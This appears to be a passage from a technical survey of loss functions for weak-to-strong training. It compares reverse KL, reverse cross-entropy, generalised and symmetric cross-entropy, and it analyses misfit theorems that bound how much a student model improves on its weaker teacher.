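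If the two directions were equally good and the settings independent, the chance of reverse KL winning in all 12 would be 1 in 4,096. The settings are not independent, because they share teachers, training data and test questions, but such a uniform result still suggests a real, though probably small, effect. Xu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the first study, tested three of the same GPT-2 pairs on both datasets. On the helpfulness data, reverse cross-entropy beat standard cross-entropy by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. On CAI-Harmless, it was better by 0.67 points for one pair and worse by less than 0.1 for the other two. With 4,000 test questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 67% is about 0.7 points, though comparing students on the same questions removes some of that uncertainty.

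Yao and colleagues also combined reverse cross-entropy with the self-training term of the confidence loss. On CAI-Harmless, with the six GPT-2 pairs, this combination consistently beat the ordinary confidence loss, which improved only modestly on cross-entropy. The gradients may explain this. If both terms have a weight of 0.5 and the hardened prediction is "yes", the ordinary confidence loss has a gradient of 0.30 for the confident student of the running example, whose probability of "yes" falls until it settles at 0.65. With reverse cross-entropy, the gradient is −0.005, so the probability rises very slowly towards 1. For the hesitant student, the gradients are similar, at −0.10 for the ordinary loss and −0.12 for the combination. The combination is therefore better at preserving the student's existing disagreements with the weak labels, including those in which the student is wrong.

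### Larger students

The same paper reports results on CAI-Harmless for Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Teacher and student | Cross-entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 7B | 95.00 | 95.07 | 95.28 | 95.36 |
| 3B, 14B | 95.90 | 95.70 | 95.80 | 96.10 |
| 7B, 14B | 96.12 | 96.44 | 96.51 | 96.82 |

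Cross-entropy and forward KL have identical gradients, so the differences of 0.07 to 0.32 points between their accuracies in the first two columns come from something other than the loss. Reverse KL beats forward KL by only 0.07 to 0.22 points and is slightly worse than cross-entropy in the middle row, so this experiment gives no clear evidence for reverse KL. Reverse cross-entropy does somewhat better, with the highest accuracy in every row and a lead of 0.20 to 0.70 points over standard cross-entropy.

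The paper's error bars are hard to use. The standard deviations are 0.15 to 0.25 points in the top row and 0.001 to 0.003 in the other two. The smaller values cannot be percentage points, because one answer in 4,000 is worth 0.025 points. If they are proportions, they equal 0.1 to 0.3 points, about the size of most of the differences between the losses.

Xu and colleagues obtained the opposite result on the same dataset with first-generation Qwen models. For students with 7 and 14 billion parameters, reverse cross-entropy was 0.5 to 1.1 points worse than standard cross-entropy on CAI-Harmless, but 0.6 to 1.4 points better on the helpfulness data.

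One possible explanation is the teacher's confidence. Students reach about 96% accuracy on CAI-Harmless but less than 70% on the helpfulness data, so teachers probably give many more uncertain labels there. Under cross-entropy, an uncertain label pulls a confident student towards 0.5. If the label is 0.45 and the student predicts 0.95, the gradient is 0.50, compared with only 0.01 under reverse cross-entropy. This would explain the pattern in the second study, but not the gains of the Qwen2.5 students on CAI-Harmless.

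Xu and colleagues built on this idea with a combined loss that applies reverse cross-entropy to the teacher's least confident labels (between 5% and 30% of the total) and standard cross-entropy to the rest. It beat standard cross-entropy in all 12 of their comparisons on the two datasets, by 0.03 to 3.2 points. The comparisons favour the combined loss, though, because each of its scores is the best from several settings of that share, while standard cross-entropy had no such setting to tune. An older alternative, symmetric cross-entropy, adds the two losses on every example. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) proposed it for noisy labels in general in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*.

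*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from a separate group, tested reverse KL as a baseline for its method. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student learned three yes/no tasks from the soft labels of either GPT-2 or a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Task | Teacher model | Teacher's accuracy | Naive fine-tuning | Reverse KL | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7 | 77.9 | 78.5 | 93.4 |
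| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2 | 72.0 | 74.1 | 89.7 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.6 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1 | 81.4 | 82.5 | 89.7 |

Reverse KL did better in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. In the best case, CosmosQA with GPT-2 as the teacher, PGR rose from 0.21 to 0.31. The results have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise. But the test is valuable because it extends the pattern to question answering and comes from researchers with no stake in reverse KL.

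### Swapped and blurred labels

Yao and colleagues tested robustness by corrupting the weak labels further. On CAI-Harmless, they swapped the teacher's probabilities for the two responses in between 10% and 50% of the training comparisons, so a label of 0.95 became 0.05. The table gives accuracy in percent for three pairs of GPT-2 models. Each figure comes from one run.

| Teacher and student | Loss | 10% swapped | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
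|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Medium | Cross-entropy | 90.1 | 86.2 | 81.6 | 72.8 | 54.0 |
| | Reverse KL | 92.4 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 80.6 | 45.4 |
| | Reverse cross-entropy | 92.0 | 90.8 | 89.5 | 81.8 | 59.7 |
| Base, Large | Cross-entropy | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 84.7 | 30.6 |
| | Reverse KL | 93.7 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 91.4 | 35.2 |
| | Reverse cross-entropy | 93.9 | 93.7 | 91.9 | 85.9 | 27.0 |
| Medium, Large | Cross-entropy | 93.8 | 92.9 | 91.7 | 85.9 | 30.0 |
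| | Reverse KL | 94.0 | 93.9 | 92.9 | 88.7 | 27.4 |
| | Reverse cross-entropy | 93.7 | 94.2 | 93.0 | 88.6 | 33.8 |

With up to 40% of the labels swapped, reverse KL beat cross-entropy in 11 of 12 cases and reverse cross-entropy beat it in 10. The largest gain was 9.0 points, for the Medium student trained with reverse cross-entropy and 40% of the labels swapped. This is far more than either reversed loss gained on ordinary weak labels.

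The fading gradient is a plausible cause. Once a student has learned the general pattern and gives the right response a probability of 0.95, a swapped label of 0.05 pulls it back with a gradient of 0.90 under cross-entropy, but only 0.28 under reverse KL and 0.14 under reverse cross-entropy. But students average out randomly swapped labels well even with cross-entropy. A real teacher's mistakes are partly systematic, and on those the reversed losses gained about a point or less in most comparisons.

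When half of the labels are swapped, they contain no net information about which response is better. Accuracy in this setting ranged from 27% to 60%, and no loss was consistently best. Reverse KL did worse than cross-entropy for two of the three pairs. Yao and colleagues warn that under extreme noise, reverse KL may make the student overconfident in the wrong answer and amplify the teacher's biases. The shared-probability example shows how this could happen, since one confident but wrong label can outweigh several uncertain but correct ones.

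Xu and colleagues tested a milder kind of corruption, moving the labels towards 0.5 without changing which class had the higher probability. In the most extreme version, a label of 0.30 became 0.4998. Students trained with cross-entropy lost accuracy rapidly as the labels approached 0.5, but those trained with reverse cross-entropy remained accurate.

The researchers attribute this to a gradient that persists under reverse cross-entropy but vanishes under the other losses as the student approaches the label. The gradient does keep its direction, but it becomes very small, falling from 0.21 to 0.0002 for the hesitant student. An optimiser such as Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, would make up for most of this reduction.

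Blurring the labels adds no new errors, since hardening them would recover the same top class. Ordinary cross-entropy on hardened labels should therefore also be unaffected by the blurring. The test is evidence that reverse cross-entropy is robust to uncertain labels, but it doesn't show that the loss is robust to incorrect ones.

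## When disagreement with the teacher guarantees improvement

Reverse KL has mostly produced small measured gains, but it is also supported by one of a family of theorems about misfit, the disagreement with the teacher that remains after the student has trained. Under certain conditions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

### Projecting the teacher onto what the student can express

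Suppose a task has two equally likely inputs, and the true probability of "yes" is 0.8 on both. The teacher gives 0.9 on one input and 0.5 on the other. The student cannot tell the inputs apart, so it has to output the same number for both. If it trains on the teacher's labels with squared error, the number that minimizes its loss is their average, 0.7.

The teacher's mean squared error against the truth is 0.05, and the misfit is 0.04. The student's error is 0.01, which is exactly 0.05 − 0.04.

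The reason is geometric. Each pair of outputs is a point in a plane, with one coordinate per input. The student can only reach points on the diagonal, where the coordinates are equal. The truth, (0.8, 0.8), is on the diagonal, and the teacher, (0.9, 0.5), is not. Training moves the student to the point on the diagonal closest to the teacher, (0.7, 0.7), the teacher's projection onto the diagonal. The line from teacher to student meets the diagonal at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance from teacher to truth equals the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

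Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this result for squared error:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

The theorem assumes nothing about the teacher, but it has three conditions. The functions the student can express must form a convex set, meaning that the student can also express any weighted average of two of them. The true function must be in this set, a condition called realizability. Training must find the function in the set that is closest to the teacher.

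To outline the proof, let g be the truth, q the teacher's output and p the trained student's. Because the set is convex, the student could take a small step from p towards g. It is already as close to q as it can get, so the step cannot bring it closer. It follows that the average of (g − p)(p − q) is at least zero. Expanding the teacher's error gives

average of (g − q)² = average of (g − p)² + average of (p − q)² + 2 × average of (g − p)(p − q),

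and dropping the last term gives the theorem.

The gain can exceed the misfit if the projection lands on the edge of the set. A student that can only output constants of at least 0.75 would output 0.75, with a misfit of 0.0425 and an error of 0.0025. The theorem guarantees only an error of at most 0.0075.

Projection removes the part of the teacher's error that the student cannot express, which here is the difference between the labels 0.9 and 0.5. The error in their average, which is 0.70 instead of 0.80, remains because the student can express it. A student that could answer the two inputs separately would copy the teacher exactly, so it would have no misfit and would not improve on the teacher. This fits the SciQ experiment of Burns and colleagues, in which linear students that could reproduce their teachers did little better than them.

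### The same misfit with three different outcomes

The theorem applies only to disagreement that remains once the student has fitted the labels as well as it can. Other disagreement may not help. If the student in the example output 0.20 on both inputs, its disagreement with the teacher would be 0.29, but its error would be 0.36. The theorem therefore doesn't justify a loss that adds disagreement on purpose, as the confidence loss does.

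Knowing the misfit is also not enough to tell whether the conditions hold. Only the true values differ between the rows of the table. The teacher predicts 0.9 and 0.5 and the student predicts 0.70 throughout, so the misfit is always 0.04.

| Truth on the two inputs | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
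| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

Only the top row satisfies realizability. In the middle row, the best constant is still 0.80, but its mean squared error against the truth is 0.01, which is small but enough to cancel the gain. In the bottom row, the teacher is perfect, so all of the student's misfit to the teacher is added error.

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for a truth that the student can only approximate and a training set of n examples. If the best function available to the student has an error of ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

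student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^(1/4)) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4)),

where C measures the complexity of the student's set of functions. The square root makes the ε term large compared with ε itself. For ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1, more than twice the misfit in the example. The terms for sample size shrink slowly, and halving them takes 16 times as many examples.

A lower loss also does not guarantee more correct answers. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 on three equally likely inputs, the teacher gives 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, and the student must again output a constant. The student settles at 0.40, which has a squared error of 0.04, compared with the teacher's 0.085. However, the student favors the less likely answer on all three inputs, while the teacher does so on only one.

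### Bregman divergences and the role of reverse KL

To extend the theorem to classification, Mulgund and Pabbaraju replaced squared distance with a Bregman divergence. Such a divergence comes from a strictly convex function ψ, and for single numbers it is

D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y).

This is the height of the curve ψ above its tangent at y, measured at x. It is zero only when x = y. The function ψ(x) = x² gives the squared distance (x − y)², and ψ(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) gives KL(p, q).

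Bregman divergences are generally not symmetric, but they satisfy a version of Pythagoras' theorem. If p is the point in a convex set that minimises D(p, q), then for every g in the set,

D(g, q) ≥ D(g, p) + D(p, q).

The student has to be the first argument of the divergence that training minimises. For KL, this means training with reverse KL. If the truth is in the student's convex set, the inequality becomes

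KL(truth, student) ≤ KL(truth, teacher) − KL(student, teacher).

Adding the entropy of the truth to KL(truth, student) and KL(truth, teacher) turns them into ordinary cross-entropy. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement in ordinary cross-entropy for a student trained on a reversed loss.

In the two-input example, a student trained with reverse KL averages the teacher's logits and outputs 0.75. The teacher's error, KL(truth, teacher), is 0.1186 and the misfit is 0.1116, so the student's error is the difference, 0.0070. A student trained with forward KL outputs 0.70, and its error on the same measure is 0.0257.

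Reverse KL gives the lower error here only because the truth is closer to 0.75 than to 0.70. If the truth were 0.65 and the labels stayed the same, both students' outputs would also stay the same, but the error would be 0.0247 with reverse KL and 0.0058 with forward KL. The theorem would still hold, since the teacher's error would be 0.1363 and the theorem guarantees only that the student improves on the teacher, not on a student trained with cross-entropy.

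Yao and colleagues independently proved the same inequality by direct calculation. Their version for finite data has error terms that shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving them takes four times as much data rather than 16 times as much.

Their extension of the result to reverse cross-entropy fails in the two-input example. For a yes/no task, the extension bounds the student's cross-entropy on the truth by ½(teacher's cross-entropy − KL(student, teacher)) + log 2. Suppose the student can output any constant from 0.001 to 0.999. Reverse cross-entropy moves it to 0.999, where its cross-entropy on the truth is 1.38. This exceeds both the bound, 0.81, and the teacher's cross-entropy, 0.62. The proof appears to contain a sign error in the entropy term.

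### What standard cross-entropy guarantees

Yao and colleagues explain why their proof for reverse KL does not extend to forward KL. The proof starts with a small step from the student's output towards the truth. With reverse KL, the relevant term is proportional to the step size, so if it is positive for a tiny step, it is also positive for the whole distance. With forward KL, the step appears inside a logarithm, so the term's sign can change as the step grows.

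The logarithm in cross-entropy causes no difficulty if the student's possible logits, rather than its probabilities, form a convex set. They do for a linear classifier, whose logit z is a weighted sum of fixed features. Cross-entropy then has its own guarantee, which follows from the gradient being zero at the minimum.

The gradient of cross-entropy on the logit is p − q, so at the minimum the average of (p − q) × feature is zero for every feature. If the truth is also a linear classifier on these features, the difference between the student's logit and the true logit is itself a weighted sum of features. The average of (p − q)(z_student − z_truth) is therefore zero too. Any three probabilities satisfy

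KL(q, g) = KL(q, p) + KL(p, g) + (q − p)(z_student − z_truth).

The last term averages to zero, which leaves

KL(student, truth) = KL(teacher, truth) − KL(teacher, student).

The gain on this measure equals the misfit exactly if training reaches the minimum and has no penalty on the weights. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's general theorem gives the same result. Their table of Bregman divergences includes one with ψ(z) = log(1 + e^z), and using it with logits makes the training loss forward KL.

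The table applies each result to the two-input example with a truth of 0.8. The units in the last three columns differ from row to row, so comparing rows does not show which loss is best.

| Training loss | Student's output | How the guarantee measures error | Teacher's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.70 | Squared error | 0.0500 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 |
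| Reverse KL | 0.75 | KL(truth, model) | 0.1186 | 0.1116 | 0.0070 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.70 | KL(model, truth) | 0.1299 | 0.1017 | 0.0282 |

The weakness of the cross-entropy guarantee is that it measures error as KL(student, truth). Experimenters report accuracy or cross-entropy on true labels, and the latter corresponds to KL(truth, student). A student can improve on one of these KL measures while getting worse on the other.

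For example, suppose two equally likely inputs have a single feature, with values 1 and 3, and the student multiplies this feature by one weight to get its logit. The true probabilities are 0.900 and 0.999, while the teacher predicts 0.900 and 0.811. After training on the teacher's labels with cross-entropy, the student predicts 0.667 and 0.889. As guaranteed, KL(model, truth) is lower for the student (0.29) than for the teacher (0.38). But KL(truth, model) rises from 0.100 to 0.130, so the student has a higher loss on true labels than the teacher.

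The guarantee is also uninformative when the true probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, because KL(model, truth) is then infinite for any model that gives the wrong answer some probability, including the teacher.

### A mixture of classifier heads

The reverse KL theorem measures error in the more useful direction, but a linear classifier does not meet its convexity condition. Yao and colleagues treat training only the last linear layer as a convex case, but Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that the sigmoid maps the convex set of logits to a non-convex set of probabilities.

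The one-feature student can express two functions without being able to express their average. A weight of zero gives a probability of 0.50 on both inputs, and the true weight gives 0.900 and 0.999. The average of these two functions gives 0.70 and 0.75, but a single weight that gives 0.70 on the first input gives 0.93 on the second rather than 0.75.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student use k linear classifiers, or heads, on the same frozen features. Its output is a weighted average of the heads' probabilities, and training adjusts both the heads and the weights of the average. Enough heads can express every such average, but an exact match could require one more head than there are distinct inputs. With k heads, the guarantee becomes

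cross-entropy(truth, student) ≤ cross-entropy(truth, teacher) − KL(student, teacher) + O(1/√k).

The proof starts from the ideal mixture with no limit on the number of heads, draws k heads at random in proportion to their weights, and averages their outputs. The average's expected divergence from the teacher exceeds the ideal mixture's by an amount that shrinks as 1/k, so at least one choice of k heads has a divergence no larger than this expected value. Converting this result into a bound on the error against the truth introduces a square root, so the extra term is O(√(c/k)) for c classes.

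The theorem also requires that the heads' probabilities not be too close to 0 or 1, which a penalty on large weights can ensure. This condition greatly affects the error term. If every head's probabilities can range from 0.1 to 0.9, the proof's main error term for a yes/no task with k = 100 can be about 2.2. A student that always answers 0.5 has a cross-entropy of only 0.69, so an error term this large makes the bound too loose to guarantee anything. Mulgund and Pabbaraju acknowledge that their experimental results look much tighter than the theorem.

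The mixture is also harder to optimize. Training a single linear classifier with cross-entropy is a convex problem, but training a mixture with reverse KL is not, so training may not reach the minimum that the theorem assumes.

### Misfit and gain in experiments

Charikar and colleagues first tested their theorem on artificial data. A randomly initialised network defined the true features, and each task was a linear function of them. The teacher's features came from a two-layer network and the student's from an eight-layer network, both pretrained on ten tasks. They then trained only the final linear layer on 100 new tasks, and the gain almost exactly equalled the misfit.

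When the researchers swapped the two networks, giving the teacher the better features, the misfit matched the amount by which the student did worse than the teacher. The same reversal happened without a swap when pretraining used only five tasks with 250 examples each, because the smaller network then learned better features than the larger one. "Strong" in these theorems therefore refers to the quality of a model's features for the task, which size alone doesn't ensure.

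The researchers then predicted properties of molecules, such as solubility, with a pretrained transformer as the student and about eight much smaller ones as teachers. They proposed choosing the student with the lowest theoretical limit on its error, which the theorem gives as the teacher's error minus the misfit. On two of three datasets, this student also had the lowest actual error. On the third, FreeSolv, the student chosen this way had an error of 5.00, compared with 3.84 for the best student.

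However, the formula did not hold as an upper limit on the student's error in any of the 24 averages that Charikar and colleagues list for the three datasets. The student's error was always higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit. On the solubility data, that difference was sometimes negative, which is impossible for a squared error. They attribute this to the extra error terms. The ranking may still be useful, but it requires the teacher's true error, and an experimenter with the true labels needed to measure that could usually measure the students' errors directly.

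For classification, Mulgund and Pabbaraju used mixtures of 100 heads and reverse KL. On artificial data with 2 to 100 classes, gain and misfit were again nearly equal, with more scatter at 100 classes.

They also ran the method on four language datasets: BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon Polarity. The smallest GPT-2 model was the teacher, and the three larger ones were students. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher. As the students got larger, misfit rose and test loss fell on all four datasets, and accuracy never fell except on BoolQ.

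On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, AlexNet taught classifiers on top of two larger pretrained networks. The student with the larger misfit again had the lower test loss, and also had higher accuracy. On ImageNet, the better student beat the 64.2% that Burns and colleagues reported for the same pair of models. But the new method differed in both the direction of the divergence and the number of heads, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either one. No experiment in the paper compares reverse KL with forward KL on the same mixture.

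The trend is also weak evidence for the theorem, because each dataset has only two or three students. A larger student with better features would probably have a lower test loss regardless of its misfit.

More specifically, the theorem predicts that the gain should be at least as large as the misfit, apart from the error term. On the real datasets, the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. Increasing the number of heads from 1 to 100 narrowed the difference on every dataset except ImageNet, where 1,000 classes make the error term large. Beyond a certain number, extra heads had little further effect.

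Mulgund and Pabbaraju traced much of the remaining difference between gain and misfit to a failure of realizability. Even students trained on true labels had a substantial test loss, so the students could not express the true function. When the researchers measured the errors of teacher and student against the predictions of the best student trained on true labels, instead of against the true labels, gain and misfit matched much more closely.

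The middle row of the earlier table shows the effect of this change. The student gains nothing when measured against the truth of 0.9 and 0.7, but when measured against the best constant, 0.80, its error is 0.01 and the teacher's is 0.05, so the gain again equals the misfit. The adjusted experiment supports the geometry of the theorem, even though the student has not become any better at the actual task.

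### Fine-tuning the whole network

All these theorems keep the student's features fixed, whereas full fine-tuning changes them. The set of functions a whole network can express is generally not convex, in either probabilities or logits, because the average of two networks' outputs is not usually the output of another network of the same size. Gradient descent also may not find the network closest to the teacher.

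Charikar and colleagues tested a milder departure from convexity by applying a nonlinear function to the final layer's output. Gain still tracked misfit for all three functions they tried. But the features stayed fixed, so the test does not show what happens when the whole network is trained. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's mixture theorem does not require the individual models to form a convex set, so in principle it could cover mixtures of whole networks. Using it this way would require training many networks together, and their experiments used only linear heads.

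The student's flexibility is a bigger obstacle than convexity. A large network with enough data and training can come close to reproducing its teacher, and the theorems then guarantee almost no gain. In the two-input example, early stopping might halt training while a student that can separate the inputs still predicts near 0.70 on both, which gives an error of about 0.01 instead of the teacher's 0.05. The theorems describe the end of training for a student that cannot separate the inputs, so an experimenter cannot use them to decide when to stop training one that can.

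Yao and colleagues accept that their assumptions may fail for complex language models with limited training data. They suggest this is one reason some of their students did not outperform their teachers.

### How minimising disagreement can limit the gain

A different result in the same paper seems to point the other way. Yao and colleagues proved that, for any student, whether or not it has trained to the minimum,

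|student's error − teacher's error| ≤ C₁ √misfit,

where error is cross-entropy or KL from the truth and the misfit can be KL in either direction. The result extends earlier bounds from *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which also proves a misfit theorem for regression. If the misfit is small, the student can be neither much worse nor much better than its teacher. Training minimises the misfit, so the objective itself limits how much the student can gain.

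Yao and colleagues also derived a tighter limit on the gain, C₂ √misfit. Both constants depend on γ, the smallest probability that any of the models gives to a class:

C₁ = (√2/γ) log(1/γ) and C₂ = √2/γ.

In the experiments, γ was 0.001, so C₂ is about 1,400 and C₁ almost 10,000. For a teacher with a cross-entropy of 0.5, the tighter limit rules out a perfect student only when the misfit is below about 0.0000001. The bounds show that a student that copies its teacher exactly cannot improve on it, but they are too loose to usefully limit the gain of a student that differs from its teacher by an ordinary amount.

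The two kinds of result are compatible. If the conditions of the reverse KL theorem hold and the misfit is m, the gain lies between m and C₂√m. In the two-input example, the misfit and the gain are both 0.1116, and the upper limit is 4.7.

The misfit theorem assumes a fixed set of functions that the student can express. Within that set, training should continue to the minimum, because the disagreement that remains there is the part of the teacher's error that the student could not copy. The upper limit matters when the set grows. If the student in the example can answer each input separately, both the misfit and the gain fall to zero. The student therefore needs features that can express the truth but not the teacher's mistakes, and changing the direction of the divergence does not provide them.

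## Losses that discount suspect labels

If a student can fit its teacher's mistakes and every label keeps its full weight, the student will eventually learn those mistakes. One response is to reduce the weight of labels that look wrong. A label may look wrong because the student assigns it a very low probability, or because the teacher gives it low confidence or changes its answer when the question is reworded.

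Losses that rely on the student's own probabilities come from research on noisy labels, much of it on images that crowdworkers or search engines labelled.

### When random flips do no harm

Suppose chance flips each yes/no label with probability η. Let L be the student's loss on the true label and L′ its loss on the opposite one. The expected loss is then

(1 − η)L + ηL′.

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its values for all the possible labels add up to a constant C, whatever the student predicts. With two classes, L′ is C − L, so the expected loss becomes

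(1 − 2η)L + ηC.

The second term does not depend on the student, and the factor 1 − 2η is positive when η is below one half. The student with the lowest expected loss on the noisy labels therefore also has the lowest loss on the true ones, which makes the loss noise-tolerant. With k classes and flips spread evenly over the wrong classes, η must be below (k − 1)/k, or 90% for ten classes.

Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because the sum of its values for "yes" and "no" depends on the student's prediction. The sum is 1.39 if the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, but 3.05 at 0.95, so randomly flipped labels penalise confident predictions. Mean absolute error (MAE) is symmetric because it equals 1 − u, where u is the student's probability for the label, and its values for the two labels always add up to 1.

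In the earlier example, the student cannot tell 100 questions apart, and 70 of them are labelled "yes". Cross-entropy led it to give "yes" a probability of 0.70, and mean absolute error (MAE) led it to give 1. If the true answer to all 100 is "yes" and the other 30 labels are random flips, MAE's result is better, because it removes doubt that comes only from the flips. The student answers "yes" every time under either loss, so in this simple case MAE improves its confidence but not its accuracy.

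The choice of loss can affect accuracy when a network can memorise individual labels. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that deep networks can memorise even random labels. Ghosh and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. With 30% of the training labels flipped, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 64.7% under cross-entropy, but only to 73.5% under MAE. The theorem does not fully explain this advantage, because a network that memorised every label would minimise MAE too. A likely reason is that a wrong label has little influence on training under MAE once the network has learned the general pattern.

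The noise rate may also vary from one input to another. For yes/no tasks, MAE still tolerates the noise if the rate is below one half on every input and the best student has zero loss on the true labels. If the best student has a loss of ρ, training on the noisy labels gives a student whose loss on the true labels is at most ρ/(1 − 2η_max), where η_max is the highest noise rate on any input. With ρ = 0.02 and a highest rate of 40%, this limit is 0.10. At 49%, the limit is 1, which provides no guarantee because MAE can never exceed 1.

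A weak teacher does not meet these conditions because its errors are not random and its noise rate on a question is either 0 or 1. Suppose it mislabels 60 of 100 questions that look alike to the student. A student trained with cross-entropy will assign the right answer a probability of 0.40, while one trained with MAE will assign it 0. A noise-tolerant loss can therefore make the student more certain of a systematic error.

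### Between cross-entropy and absolute error

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a family of losses that runs from cross-entropy to MAE:

L = (1 − u^r)/r, with r between 0 and 1.

The loss becomes cross-entropy as r approaches 0 and equals MAE at r = 1. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by u^r, so a label loses most of its weight when the student assigns it a low probability.

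Suppose the experimenter hardens the teacher's label in the running example to "no", although the true answer is "yes". The confident student gives this label a probability of 0.05, and the hesitant one 0.45. At r = 0.7, the weights u^r are 0.12 and 0.57. The table also shows how many steps the confident student needs to switch to "no" if each step subtracts exactly the gradient from its logit.

| Loss on the hard label "no" | Gradient at p = 0.95 | Gradient at p = 0.55 | Steps until the confident student answers "no" |
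|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.55 | 4 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, r = 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 15 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.05 | 0.25 | 26 |
| Truncated generalised cross-entropy | 0 | 0 | Never |

Generalised cross-entropy greatly slows the damage to the confident student, but the hesitant student still switches after a single step. MAE does not prevent this switch either. Like the reversed divergences, both losses protect only students that are already confident.

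The exponent r trades off noise tolerance against ease of training. On the 100 questions with 70 correct labels, generalised cross-entropy with r = 0.7 is lowest at a probability of 0.94, compared with 0.70 for cross-entropy and 1 for MAE. Zhang and Sabuncu also prove an upper bound on how much random label flips can increase the loss on true labels. For two classes, r = 0.7 and a flip rate of 30%, the bound is 0.25, where the maximum possible loss is 1.43. The bound shrinks to zero at r = 1.

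The truncated version in the last row makes the loss constant when the student's probability for a label is below a threshold, which removes the gradient. Zhang and Sabuncu set the threshold at 0.5, so on a yes/no task the student ignores every label it disagrees with. The hesitant student now keeps its answer, but so does a student that is wrong. The same happens when the confidence loss gives the student's own prediction more than half the weight. Zhang and Sabuncu warn that a network's predictions at the start of training are a poor basis for discarding labels.

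### Correct labels that look improbable

A student can assign a low probability to a label because the label is wrong or because the student has not yet learned that kind of example. If the confident student were wrong and the teacher's "no" were correct, every gradient in the table would be unchanged. Cross-entropy would correct the student in four steps and generalised cross-entropy in 15, but the truncated loss would never correct it.

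Zhang and Sabuncu measured this drawback on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, using clean labels. The best accuracy with MAE after 2,000 passes over the data was 38.3%, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven passes. They trained with Adam, which rescales its steps, but this does not restore the balance between easy and difficult examples.

Underfitting should be less of a problem on yes/no tasks. A student that starts with equal probabilities for 100 classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.01, so the gradient on its logit is 0.99 in size under cross-entropy, 0.04 under generalised cross-entropy with r = 0.7, and 0.01 under MAE. With two classes, the sizes are 0.50, 0.31 and 0.25. In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, MAE matched cross-entropy on clean film reviews but was four percentage points worse on a news dataset with 50 classes. *Asymmetric Loss Functions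 for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) likewise describes underfitting as the usual weakness of symmetric losses, and proposes a broader family that is easier to optimise.

Symmetric cross-entropy tries to avoid underfitting by keeping some ordinary cross-entropy in the loss:

L = α × cross-entropy + β × reverse cross-entropy.

Despite its name, symmetric cross-entropy does not satisfy the symmetry condition, because its cross-entropy term does not. Wang and colleagues proposed it after finding that noisy labels hurt some classes much more than others. They flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and trained a network with cross-entropy. The network reached more than 90% accuracy on the easiest class but only about 60% on one of the hardest. Even on correctly labelled images of that hard class, its average confidence in the right answer was about 0.5. With symmetric cross-entropy, accuracy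 ranged from 75% to 95% across the classes.

If the label is hard and a negative constant A replaces log 0, the reverse cross-entropy term is −A(1 − u), where u is the probability the model gives the label. This is MAE multiplied by a constant, so symmetric cross-entropy is a weighted mixture of cross-entropy and MAE, as *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) points out.

The mixture can increase the gradient from a wrong label. With α = β = 1 and A = −5, the hard "no" of the running example has a gradient of 1.19 for the confident student and 1.79 for the hesitant one, both larger than under cross-entropy alone. Reducing α to 0.1 lowers them to 0.33 and 1.29. This gives the confident student some protection, but the hesitant student's gradient is still more than twice what it would be under cross-entropy. The mixture can help only if the correct labels of similar examples also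 have larger gradients, which is reasonable to expect if the errors are random.

Researchers still use and extend these losses. *NLKI* (2025) applies symmetric and generalised cross-entropy to questions about images, in datasets where it estimates that 10% to 30% of labels are wrong. It switches to the robust loss only after an initial phase of training, to avoid slow learning at the start. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* gives a general method for making a loss symmetric and applies it to generalised cross-entropy, but the method's guarantee still assumes uniform noise.

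The evidence so far from weak-to-strong training is negative. Burns and colleagues tried generalised cross-entropy and found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy. They did not fully tune their preliminary methods, so a different exponent might have done better. But the result fits the theory. Generalised cross-entropy discounts a wrong label only while the student gives it low probability, and a real teacher's mistakes are partly predictable. As the student learns the pattern behind a mistake, its probability for the wrong label rises, and the loss gives that label more weight.

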